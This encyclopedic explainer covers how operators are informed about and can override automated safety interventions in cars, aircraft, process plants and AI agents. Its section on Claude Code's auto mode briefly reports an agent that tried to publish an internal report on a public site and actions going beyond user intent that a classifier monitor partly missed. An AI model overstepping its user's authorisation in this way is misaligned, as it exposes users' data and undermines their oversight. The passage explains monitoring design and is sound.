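# Keeping operators informed and able to override automated safety interventions

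## What a runtime safety system is and where the operator fits

A runtime safety system is a protective layer that monitors a machine or software agent while it works and intervenes when harm seems near. Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar kind. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had it, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a rule from the US road-safety regulator. Other systems pull an aircraft up before it hits the ground, or block a command that an AI agent is about to run. The machine usually also has an operator, such as a driver, pilot, clinician, plant operator or user of an AI agent. Designers must decide what to tell the operator before, during and after an intervention. They must also decide when the operator can override the system, which means stopping, reversing or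 preventing an intervention, or proceeding despite a warning.

### A car brakes by itself

Suppose a driver is looking at the radio when the traffic ahead stops. Hyundai's owner's manual page *Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist operation* describes how the car responds. When the system detects the vehicle in front, it warns the driver with a message, a blinking light, a sound and a vibrating steering wheel. If the risk grows and the car is travelling at about 10 to 60 km/h, the system applies the brakes and shows a new message. After the car stops, the system displays a message to drive carefully and holds the brakes for about two more seconds before releasing them. Hyundai therefore instructs drivers to press the brake pedal immediately and check their surroundings. Toyota's *PCS (Pre-Collision System)* cautions drivers not to rely on its automatic braking at all to hold a stopped car.

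The driver can end Hyundai's automatic braking early by pressing the accelerator very hard or steering sharply. The UN regulation on emergency braking, an appendix to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), lets the driver take control "at any time through a conscious action".

Most runtime safety systems have the same parts as this one. The monitor checks whether danger is near. A decision rule determines whether the driver's command or the system's reaches the brakes. The braking is the intervention, and the return of control afterwards is the hand-back. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, calls this arrangement run time assurance. Many designs also include a backup controller, which computes a safe action to use in place of the requested one.

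The protective layer does not depend on how the main controller works, so the same design can guard a human driver or a neural network. Engineers also don't have to prove that a complicated controller is safe in every situation, which explains much of the layer's appeal for machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes it the last layer of protection, after design, testing and verification.

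A monitor has to intervene while the machine can still avoid harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor therefore checks whether a safe way out still exists, and engineers call the states that have one the safe set. Some monitors compare the machine's state with a region that engineers worked out in advance. Others simulate the backup manoeuvre while the machine runs and intervene when the simulation shows that the manoeuvre will soon no longer work. Either way, a correct intervention comes before anything has visibly gone wrong, so an operator judging by the current situation may see no reason for it.

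### Switching to a backup, or changing the command a little

The simplest decision rule is a switch. In the Simplex architecture, the main controller runs until the monitor detects a problem, and then the backup controller takes over completely. A minimal-change filter instead keeps as much of the requested command as safety allows:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\underset{u\,\in\,U_{\text{safe}}(x)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2$$

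Here $x$ is the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The operator or main controller requests the command $u_{\text{des}}$, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the brakes or motors. The set $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ contains every command that the machine can carry out and that keeps it in the safe set, and $u$ is any one of these commands. The double bars denote the distance between two commands, and "arg min" means "the $u$ that makes this quantity smallest". If the request is safe, the smallest distance is zero and the request passes unchanged.

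A car heading for a wall shows how the two designs differ. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall in metres, $v$ the speed in metres per second and $u$ the acceleration, which is negative during braking. Assume the brakes can deliver 9 m/s², the deceleration the UN regulation uses to define a dry road with good grip. The car then needs $v^2/18$ metres to stop, or 12.5 m at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The spare distance is $h=d-v^2/18$, and the car can stop in time as long as $h$ is not negative.

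A switch does nothing until the spare distance reaches zero, then brakes at full force. For a car travelling at a steady 15 m/s, this happens 12.5 m from the wall, 0.83 seconds before the car would hit it. A minimal-change filter limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. A common rule is $dh/dt\ge-\alpha h$, where the designer picks the constant $\alpha$. Since $dh/dt=-v-vu/9$, setting $\alpha$ to 1 per second limits acceleration to $u\le 9(h/v-1)$. The table gives the result for a car that reaches each distance at 15 m/s.

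| Distance to wall | Ceiling on acceleration | Filter, driver holding speed | Filter, driver braking at 3 m/s² | Switch, driver holding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5 m | +9 m/s² | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 27.5 m | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 20 m | −4.5 m/s² | −4.5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 12.5 m | −9 m/s² | −9 | −9 | −9 |

At 20 m, the driver who is already braking gets an extra 1.5 m/s² of braking and may barely notice. But the filter starts to interfere at 27.5 m, one second before the switch would. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 delays this to 20 m, but the braking then has to build up over a shorter distance. No setting gives the driver both complete freedom until the last moment and a gentle correction.

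Real systems need more room than this. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA study of drones, models a monitor that checks the state only at intervals, and its proofs limit how long those intervals can be. If the car's monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 m between checks, so a switch has to act at 14 m. Warnings also require more distance. A 2026 proposal to amend the UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, calls for a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if there is too little time. At 15 m/s, the car travels 12 m in 0.8 seconds.

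Engineers disagree about which design behaves more roughly. Hobbs and colleagues associate switching with chatter, a rapid flicker between commands that wears out equipment and feels abrupt to passengers. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, trace chatter to a main controller that keeps pushing against the edge of the safe set and is repeatedly overridden. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, blame it on filters that solve an optimisation problem as they run. They criticise Simplex instead for restricting the main controller too much when engineers can certify only a small region for the backup. Smoothness therefore seems to depend on the implementation as well as on the choice between a switch and a filter.

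The choice is narrower for software agents because many of their commands cannot change by degrees. There is no slightly safer version of a request to delete a database, for example. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that examines a change an AI agent proposes to cloud infrastructure and decides whether it may run. The gate's assurance is only probabilistic because its decision depends on what the change means, whereas the braking example has an exact boundary, at least on paper. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the switching design to what an AI system outputs to a person, with a fallback policy that replaces the AI's choice when the monitor predicts harm.

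### When control comes back

The system needs a separate rule for handing control back to the operator. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the machine is back in the safe set. With a switch, the braking in the wall example can create a little spare distance, after which the system returns control while the driver is still pressing the accelerator, and the brakes come on again.

A latched intervention persists until the machine or the operator meets a stated condition. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can end after a fixed time, when the machine reaches a particular configuration, or when a human operator assesses the problem and returns control. Hyundai's braking releases after about two seconds at a standstill, while the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Slagel and colleagues use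 a separate test for returning control, and they require that any state that passes it also passes the original safety test. Otherwise, returning control could immediately trigger a new intervention.

Some interventions end the task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews systems that bring a failing vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping on the shoulder. If an intervention latches, the operator's ordinary commands may do nothing until the release condition is met. An operator who does not know that condition cannot easily tell whether the system is waiting for it or the controls have failed.

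### Four places for the operator

The requested command in the formula above does not always come from a person. The operator can fit into the system in four places.

In the car with automatic braking, the driver is the operator, and the system corrects the driver's own input. The driver overrides the system with the same pedals and wheel used for driving, so some inputs are ambiguous. Toyota's system may treat a hard press on the accelerator as evasive action and hold back its emergency braking. But at up to about 15 km/h, with an obstacle ahead, another function of the same system responds to a hard press by restraining the engine or braking lightly. Final authority, the power to prevail when the operator and the automation give different commands, can therefore change with speed within a single car.

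The operator can also supervise the automation that the safety system corrects. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation behind a crewed one. A minimal-change filter corrects the network to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area, while a safety pilot on board monitors the network and the filter. Such a supervisor may be able to change the filter's sensitivity, trigger the recovery manoeuvre by hand or switch the protection off in advance (a bypass). The filter's interventions don't change the supervisor's own commands, so the supervisor may not notice them without a display or an alert.

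A gatekeeper approves actions before they happen. The system stops and shows the gatekeeper an approval prompt (a request to allow or refuse the action), and the gatekeeper's answer becomes part of the decision rule. This works only when the action can wait. An AI agent's command can often wait for minutes, but the driver in the wall example has 0.83 seconds.

The fallback is the person who takes over when the automation reaches its limits or gives up control. The safety pilot in the flight test also has this role and can take the controls at any time. So does the inattentive driver from the opening example. The system corrects the driver by braking, and two seconds after the car stops, the driver has to hold it still. Takeover, in which the operator takes control from the automation, is hardest for someone who has just been doing something else.

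### Two ways for a monitor to be wrong

A monitor can intervene when there is no danger, or it can miss a real one. Toyota lists more than a dozen situations in which each error can occur. Its system may brake for a roadside object on a curve, a parking barrier that is about to open, or a painted pattern that looks like an obstacle. It may fail to detect a pedestrian who is squatting, pushing a stroller, or shorter than about one metre.

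Lowering one error usually raises the other, because the monitor has to choose a threshold using uncertain measurements. If the sensor in the switching system at 15 m/s can be wrong by 2 m in either direction, the system has to brake at a reading of 14.5 m to catch every real emergency, since the true distance may already be 12.5 m. But the true distance may also be 16.5 m, and then the brakes come on about a quarter of a second early, when the driver might still have acted. A trigger at 10.5 m never fires early, but it can leave the car 8.5 m from the wall before braking starts, and the car then hits the wall at about 30 km/h. A better sensor or a better prediction can reduce both errors.

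When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most interventions needless. If one approach in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor brakes needlessly in one of every 10,000 safe approaches, drivers will experience about ten needless interventions for each necessary one.

Which error matters more depends on the machine. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, which should almost never fail to detect a person in the way, with a fighter's ground-collision system, where an unneeded manoeuvre interrupts the mission. NHTSA's rule includes tests for both crash avoidance and false activation. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that carmakers do not know when the rule will take effect or in what form.

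A nuisance intervention is one that the operator regards as unnecessary or too early, even if the monitor was right about the facts. The UN regulation warns against false braking so frequent that it encourages drivers to switch the system off, which removes its protection entirely. Drivers who leave it on may develop alert fatigue, a decline in proper responses after exposure to many warnings or prompts.

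What operators can do at the moment of an intervention depends on their situation awareness, that is, whether they perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. The driver looking at the radio has little situation awareness when the brakes come on. The result may be an automation surprise, in which the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the operator did not expect. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a minimal-change filter for drivers in a racing simulator partly because they expected last-moment switching to cause such surprises.

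## How overrides work in cars, aircraft, process plants and AI agents

Operators have much more control over some runtime safety systems than others. A driver can cancel automatic braking by flooring the accelerator, while a chemical plant operator usually cannot stop an emergency shutdown once it has begun. Many machines combine several override mechanisms, some easy to use and some deliberately difficult. Standards, laws and design documents describe what operators are allowed to do, but not how well they do it under pressure.

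### Cancelling before the system acts

Operators keep the most control when they can decide before anything happens. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that asks the user and waits for an answer before it runs a command or modifies a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the user refuses, nothing has changed and the user has no control to take back.

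In a process plant, the safety system acts unless the operator corrects the problem first. When a temperature, pressure or level crosses a set limit, the system closes valves or stops pumps, which engineers call a trip. An alarm usually sounds at a milder limit first, because a trip disrupts production. Suppose the alarm on a reactor is set at 180°C and the trip at 200°C. If the temperature is rising by 2°C a minute, the operator has ten minutes from the alarm to restore the cooling. An operator who succeeds keeps control throughout. The plant's control system normally records the alarm and the operator's actions with their times.

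A driver has much less time to intervene. UN Regulation 152, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure reproduces with amendments up to January 2026, requires the collision warning to use at least two of sound, touch and light. The driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The warning has to come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking only when the obstacle is a car ahead and the closing speed is too high for the system to avoid the crash. For a pedestrian or cyclist, the warning may come at the same time as the braking, so the driver may have no chance to cancel the braking in advance.

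The US standard, FMVSS 127, specifies the warning in more detail (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, text as of August 2026). The car must show a steady red symbol close to the driver's forward line of sight and sound 6 to 12 pulses a second. It must also mute or turn down other audio, such as music, when the warning starts.

### Overpowering the system with a pedal or a wheel

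Once automatic braking has started, the UN regulation lets the driver interrupt it by any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency. Its examples are flooring the accelerator and operating the direction indicator. Each carmaker chooses the actions and gives a list to the testing body, which attaches it to the test report. The clauses on interruption don't require the carmaker to give drivers the list. They also don't specify how long an interruption lasts or when the system may brake again.

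These inputs can mislead the system, since a driver who means to brake may hit the accelerator by mistake. Regulators are still working on the subject. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a proposal on false activation and driver intervention that France submitted in September 2025. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the responsible UN working party asked for a further supplement, containing editorial corrections, to go to a vote in June 2026.

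FMVSS 127 has no clause on interrupting braking that is already under way. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on. The tests therefore don't show what a hard press on the accelerator would do, and carmakers have to decide that themselves.

Boeing uses force in a more graduated way on the 777, where computers carry the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. If the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back to roll it towards 30 degrees. The pilot can hold the wheel against this force, and turning it fully still moves the control surfaces fully. To stay below a minimum speed, the pilot has to keep pulling on the control column, and to stay above the maximum speed, the pilot has to keep pushing.

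The pilot can also feel the limit through this force, without looking at a display. The protection resumes when the pilot stops pushing or pulling, so there is no separate hand-back for the crew to miss. Boeing chose this design because it believes pilots should have final authority, since engineers cannot foresee every situation. The company departed from this principle with the 737 MAX's automatic trim, which pilots could not stop by pulling on the column.

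US rules require flight recorders on newer airliners to record the forces that pilots apply to the cockpit controls, so investigators can reconstruct a pilot's attempt to override an automated limit. The main requirements of the two braking rules for cars do not include recording when the system braked or when the driver cancelled the braking.

US crash recorders fall under a separate rule, part 563 of the federal transport regulations, which defines a recordable event mainly by a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Braking at 9 m/s² changes the speed by only about 5 km/h in that time. The recorder may therefore keep no record of a successful intervention, or of a false one that the driver cancelled, unless the carmaker chooses to store more. NHTSA (2025) proposed phasing in an update to the rule from September 2028, with full compliance from September 2031.

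### Disconnecting the system

A disconnect switch lets the operator override the automation without having to keep pushing. The 777 has a switch that disconnects the main flight-control computers. The pilots' commands then go to the control surfaces more directly, and the limits on bank and speed no longer apply. The cockpit displays an alert, and the crew can try to restore normal operation by moving the switch back. On the F-16, the pilot can interrupt an automatic pull-up with a paddle switch on the control stick.

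Disconnecting a safety system makes sense when the system has gone wrong, for example because a sensor is feeding it false data. It is a poor response to a single unwanted intervention because it also removes protection against the next real danger. The operator then has to remember that the protection is off, possibly during an emergency that takes all of the crew's attention.

In Claude Code, leaving the automatic approval mode can lead to either more or less checking. The user can return to approving each action by hand, using a keyboard shortcut or a menu, or choose a mode that skips the permission checks altogether. Anthropic named the command-line option for skipping them "dangerously-skip-permissions", which serves as a warning.

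### Bypassing the system for a limited time

The main risk of a bypass is that someone forgets to turn the protection back on. Car regulators address this by requiring the system to turn itself back on, but UN and US rules differ on whether drivers should have an off switch.

| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling braking under way | Required, through a "positive action" | No clause |
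| Off switch for the driver | Optional | Banned, except in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies |
| Effort needed to switch off | At least two deliberate actions, at no more than 10 km/h | No clause |
| Automatic switching off | Allowed in situations the carmaker lists, such as off-road use, towing or a car wash | Allowed in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, or when another active vehicle system interferes |
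| Return to normal | At each new start of the engine or motor | At each new ignition cycle, except where the driver had selected low-range four-wheel drive |
| What the driver sees | A constant warning light while the system is off | A warning light for a malfunction or for performance below the standard |

Under the UN rule, drivers who may have a good reason to switch the system off can do so, but they are unlikely to do it by accident or in haste. If the system brakes by mistake on a motorway, the driver must slow to 10 km/h before switching it off. It then stays off for the rest of the journey, because an automatic engine restart at traffic lights doesn't count as a new start.

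The UN regulation allows the same yellow warning light to mean that the emergency braking system has failed, that the driver has switched it off, or that bad weather has made it temporarily unavailable. The light may also flash as part of a collision warning. A driver who sees it glowing steadily knows that the protection is missing, but may not know why or whether it will return. While an automated driving function controls the car's speed, the regulation allows emergency braking to be suspended without any indication, as long as the car can avoid collisions at least as well as it would with emergency braking active.

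The US rule bans the off switch, so a driver annoyed by false braking cannot turn the system off. This makes preventing false braking more important. The rule's false-activation tests include driving over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. Any automatic braking there must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

The current automatic emergency braking mandate applies to most new vehicles from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031 in a press release titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the change is still a proposal open to comment. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

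Plants need bypasses for more ordinary reasons. A technician may have to test a pressure sensor without shutting down the reactor, or a low-flow trip may prevent operators from starting a pump, which has no flow until it runs. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows a plant to keep running with part of its safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. One such measure is to station an operator at a gauge with a manual shutdown button. The plant must also set a time limit for the bypass.

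A simple calculation shows why the time matters. Let $p$ be the probability that a protective function fails when the plant needs it, and let $f$ be the fraction of the year for which it is bypassed. If dangerous situations are equally likely at any time and nothing else replaces the function, its average probability of failure is

$$P=(1-f)\,p+f$$

The first term covers the time when the function is in service, and the second covers the time when it cannot work. If a function fails once in 100 demands, $p=0.01$. A bypass of eight hours a year raises $P$ only to 0.011. A bypass of one week raises it to 0.029, nearly three times the original value, and one forgotten for 30 days raises it to 0.091. The function then reduces risk roughly tenfold instead of the hundredfold its designers counted on.

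IEC 61511 therefore requires that operators be alerted, by an alarm or through a procedure, when any part of the safety system is bypassed. Written procedures must cover how staff control the bypass and clear it afterwards, and the plant keeps a log of bypasses. A car can rely on a reset at the next start, but a plant may run for months without stopping, so a person usually has to end the bypass. The log lets the next shift find any bypass that is still in place.

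### Asking a second person

A plant operator who wants a bypass is often under pressure to keep production going, so IEC 61511 requires bypasses to be authorised and protected against unauthorised use, for instance with a key lock or password. The standard leaves much of the detail to the company. Often, a shift supervisor approves short bypasses, a more senior manager approves long ones, and a form records who asked, who agreed, the reason and when the bypass must end.

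The second person can check whether the first has overlooked something, and shares the responsibility. Like other approvals, this check works only when the action can wait. It can also become a formality if the supervisor signs every form without thinking about the risk, which the standard cannot prevent by requiring a signature.

Organisations that use Claude Code can involve a second person in advance, an administrator who can choose the mode in which sessions start or turn off automatic approval mode. The administrator can also add rules that forbid certain actions even when a user asks for them, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes. Unlike the plant supervisor, the administrator decides before knowing the particular case, so a user with an unusual but legitimate need has to get the settings changed or find another way to do the work.

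### When the operator cannot override

A plant's trip is the clearest case of an intervention that operators cannot override. Once the safety system closes a valve, the operator should not be able to reopen it with the normal controls. IEC 61511 requires the process to stay in its safe state until someone resets the system, unless the design specification provides otherwise. Resetting the trip and restarting the process are usually separate steps. The interface should show that a protective action occurred. Many plants also record the order in which signals changed so that engineers can find the original cause.

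The standard normally requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown, such as an emergency button that doesn't depend on the safety system's logic. Operators can therefore stop the plant themselves, but they cannot keep it running when the safety system shuts it down. This is reasonable when stopping is safe and a false alarm mainly results in lost production. It would make little sense in an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-flight.

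Airbus instead uses something close to a minimal-change filter. The pilot keeps flying the aircraft, but the flight-control computers limit its maneuvers. In their normal mode on the A320 family, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose more than 30 degrees, or pull more than 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, where 1 g is the load in level flight. The computers also keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall.

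In a level turn at bank angle $\phi$, the load on the aircraft is $1/\cos\phi$ times its normal weight. At 67 degrees this is about 2.6 g, so the bank limit roughly matches the load limit. At 35 degrees, where the 777's wheel begins to push back, the load is only 1.2 g. Airbus also has a gentler zone, in which an A320 banked beyond 33 degrees rolls back to 33 when the pilot releases the stick. The two makers are more alike in ordinary flying than is usually suggested, and differ mainly in what happens when a pilot keeps trying to bank further.

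Airbus argues that a limit the pilot cannot override helps when the pilot sees a mountain ahead or flies into a sudden downdraught. The pilot can immediately pull the stick fully back and get nearly the best climb the aircraft can deliver, without stalling it or damaging its structure. If pulling harder could override the limit, the pilot would have to find the aircraft's limits by feel, and fear may make them pull too hard or not hard enough.

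Boeing counters that an aircraft can sometimes safely exceed the limit its computer sets. Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times their limit load, so a wing rated for 2.5 g should survive 3.75 g, though it may bend permanently. That damage is better than hitting the ground. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 dived out of control over the Pacific and experienced about 5 g during the upset and recovery. It was badly damaged but landed. The case shows that an aircraft can survive loads beyond its limit, but not how often pilots would benefit from being able to exceed it. At low speed, pulling harder doesn't help because the wing stalls before it can generate a dangerous load.

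False sensor data is a stronger argument against hard limits. If faulty readings indicate that the aircraft is about to stall when it isn't, the computer may push the nose down and block the pilot's command to raise it. Airbus pilots can override this, though less directly than by pulling harder. In December 2014 the European aviation regulator issued an emergency directive for A320-family aircraft on which the sensors for the wing's angle had become blocked. It told crews to switch off two of the three air data units, which puts the aircraft into a degraded mode without the faulty protection. Pilots therefore have to diagnose the problem and remember a procedure before they can override the computer.

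The main flight display marks the attitude limits in green and replaces these marks with amber crosses when the protection is lost. Control usually returns to the pilot smoothly, because the limit has no effect once the pilot demands less. To leave the stall protection, however, the pilot has to push the stick forward; letting go is not enough. Flight recorders store the stick movements and the aircraft's response, so investigators can see when the two diverged.

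### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these mechanisms. An AI model called a classifier allows or blocks actions in place of the user, who would otherwise have approved each one. Reading files and editing them within the project normally need no check. The classifier examines riskier actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, after a trial in which it blocked far more planted dangerous commands than human testers did.

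When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block. Often the agent finds one without asking the user, who may hear of the block late or not at all. In one case inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.

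The user can often override a block by giving clearer permission. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project) and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the local copies. The user can then tell the agent to delete the shared copies too.

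An override given in ordinary conversation is easy to express but hard to interpret. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it let 17 percent of them through. The sample is small, so the exact rate is uncertain. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark or an earlier approval as permission. A car has much the same problem when it treats a mistaken press of the accelerator as deliberate.

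Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. If such errors were independent, three in a row would almost never happen by chance, so a run of three suggests that the agent keeps attempting something the classifier doesn't allow. Errors alone could trigger the limit of twenty, but at that rate it would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

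If the agent is running without a user present, Claude Code ends the process because there is nobody to ask. This resembles a trip in a process plant, except that a half-finished programming task may not be in a safe state, for example if a database change is only partly complete.

The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, even with the user's consent. The main example is sending code or passwords to an outside destination. This is a hard limit on the agent, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either option takes a separate, deliberate step, much as the UN rule requires two actions to switch off automatic braking.

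Auto mode also suspends broad permissions that the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python program without asking, which would let almost any command skip the classifier. It restores these permissions when the user switches to another mode. Narrower permissions, such as permission to run a code formatter, remain in force.

Anthropic's two accounts describe neither a log of blocked actions for the user nor what ends the period of manual approval. The refusal does enter the agent's working record of the session, which may help someone reconstruct what happened. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

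### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit applicants. It also covers AI in the safety components of certain regulated products. Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws, and a general programming agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands.

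Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
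- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last two powers differ in practice. A recruiter who disregards a ranking of job applicants changes one decision, whereas stopping the system affects every decision it would have made next. Reversing a decision may also be impossible by the time anyone notices the error, for instance if the employer has already hired someone else.

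The requirement that a system stop in a safe state matters most when the AI is itself the monitor in a protective layer. A stop button that only switched off the AI would leave the machine unprotected, so the designer would need to decide what should happen instead, such as moving the machine to a safe position or handing the task to a simpler backup. Article 14 does not specify which, and its wording "appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for systems in which an operator cannot cancel every intervention.

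The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In a plant, by contrast, the second person approves a departure from the machine's protection rather than the use of its output.

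Other articles of the Act require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. For biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who confirmed the match. Operators get the information they need in advance mainly from the provider's instructions for use. The Act sets no general procedure for restarting a system after someone has stopped it.

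These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted in 2026 as part of the digital omnibus package moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

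## Theory: when to inform, ask or overrule the operator

Operators have very different powers over automatic braking, flight protection and plant shutdowns, and theory can explain some of the differences. Researchers often start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the machine acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese risk engineer, and colleagues added a level 6.5, at which the machine announces an action and then carries it out without waiting for an answer. Automatic braking after a short warning fits level 6.5. The best level for a machine depends on how often its interventions are right, how much time the operator has, and how much harm each kind of mistake would cause.

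### How often an alarm is right

A monitor can detect nearly every danger and still be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Let $p$ be the base rate, the fraction of situations that are dangerous. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the fraction of dangerous situations in which the monitor sounds an alarm, and let $f$ be the false alarm rate, the fraction of safe situations in which it does so. The chance that an alarm is true is then

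$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

The numerator represents true alarms and the denominator represents all alarms. If $p=0.001$, $d=0.99$ and $f=0.01$, then 100 out of 100,000 situations are dangerous, and the monitor sounds an alarm in 99 of them. It also sounds an alarm in 999 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are true, or about 9 percent.

Better detection hardly helps, since even if the monitor never missed a danger, only 9.1 percent of its alarms would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001 raises that figure to 50 percent. For nine in ten alarms to be true, the monitor could sound falsely in only about one of every 9,000 safe situations. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed research on how people use automation and identified false alarms as a common reason operators neglect automated aids. Designers had often set the alarm threshold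 without considering the base rate.

Ignoring such alarms can be reasonable. An operator who needs two minutes to check each alarm spends about 22 minutes for every real danger. If that time is taken from other work that prevents harm, checking every alarm may make things worse. In general, responding is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than about 11 times what is lost by responding once. The operator may also have information the monitor lacks, for example that the car ahead has almost finished turning off the road.

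Still, the chance of danger is 9 percent once the alarm has sounded, 90 times the 0.1 percent before it. A pilot who hears a ground warning in cloud should climb at those odds, because an unnecessary climb does little harm and a crash may kill everyone on board.

If a second sensor with the same error rates confirms the alarm, the chance of danger rises from 9 to about 91 percent. This assumes that the sensors err independently, which two cameras facing the same low sun would not. An operator can also serve as the second source of evidence, but only by looking at the situation afresh. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low.

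The same monitor is far more trustworthy when it is silent than when it sounds an alarm. The chance of danger during silence is only about 1 in 99,000, so operators have good reason to stop checking for themselves. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA report (Billings, 1991), describes this happening with cockpit alerts that designers had intended as a backup. After long periods of dependable service, pilots came to rely on altitude alerts and warnings about an incorrect takeoff setup as their main protection. When the takeoff warning failed, some crews did not notice that they had skipped the check themselves.

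### Whether there is time for a veto

A veto is usable only if

$$T>t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{recover}}$$

Here $T$ is the time until harm occurs if nobody does anything. The next three terms are the times the operator needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. The last term is how long before the harm the machine must begin its recovery. The three operator terms follow a scheme that Curry and Gai proposed in 1976, in which a person has to detect a failure, identify it and then correct it. MITRE, a US research organisation, describes this scheme in a review of work on failure detection.

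The car approaching a wall at 15 m/s must start braking 0.83 seconds before it would hit. Suppose an inattentive driver needs 0.5 seconds to notice a message, 1 second to understand it and 0.3 seconds to press a pedal (takeover experiments provide measured values). A system that asked permission and waited for an answer would have to ask at least 2.6 seconds before the collision, when the car is about 40 m from the wall. A warning 0.8 seconds before braking would come one second too late for the driver to answer.

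Asking earlier would make most of the monitor's questions needless. At 40 m, the driver can still stop by braking fairly gently, at a little under 3 m/s², and many attentive drivers would be about to brake anyway. The monitor cannot easily distinguish them from drivers who have seen nothing. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on collision warnings, describes a fundamental trade-off in which earlier alerts give drivers more time but are more often unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust.

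The driver can still try to cancel the braking once it has begun. But stopping from 15 m/s at full force takes 1.7 seconds, and the inattentive driver needs 1.8 seconds to respond, so the car stops before that driver can override it. A driver who was already watching the road does not need the extra second to understand the situation and can cancel after 0.8 seconds, while the car is still moving at 28 km/h.

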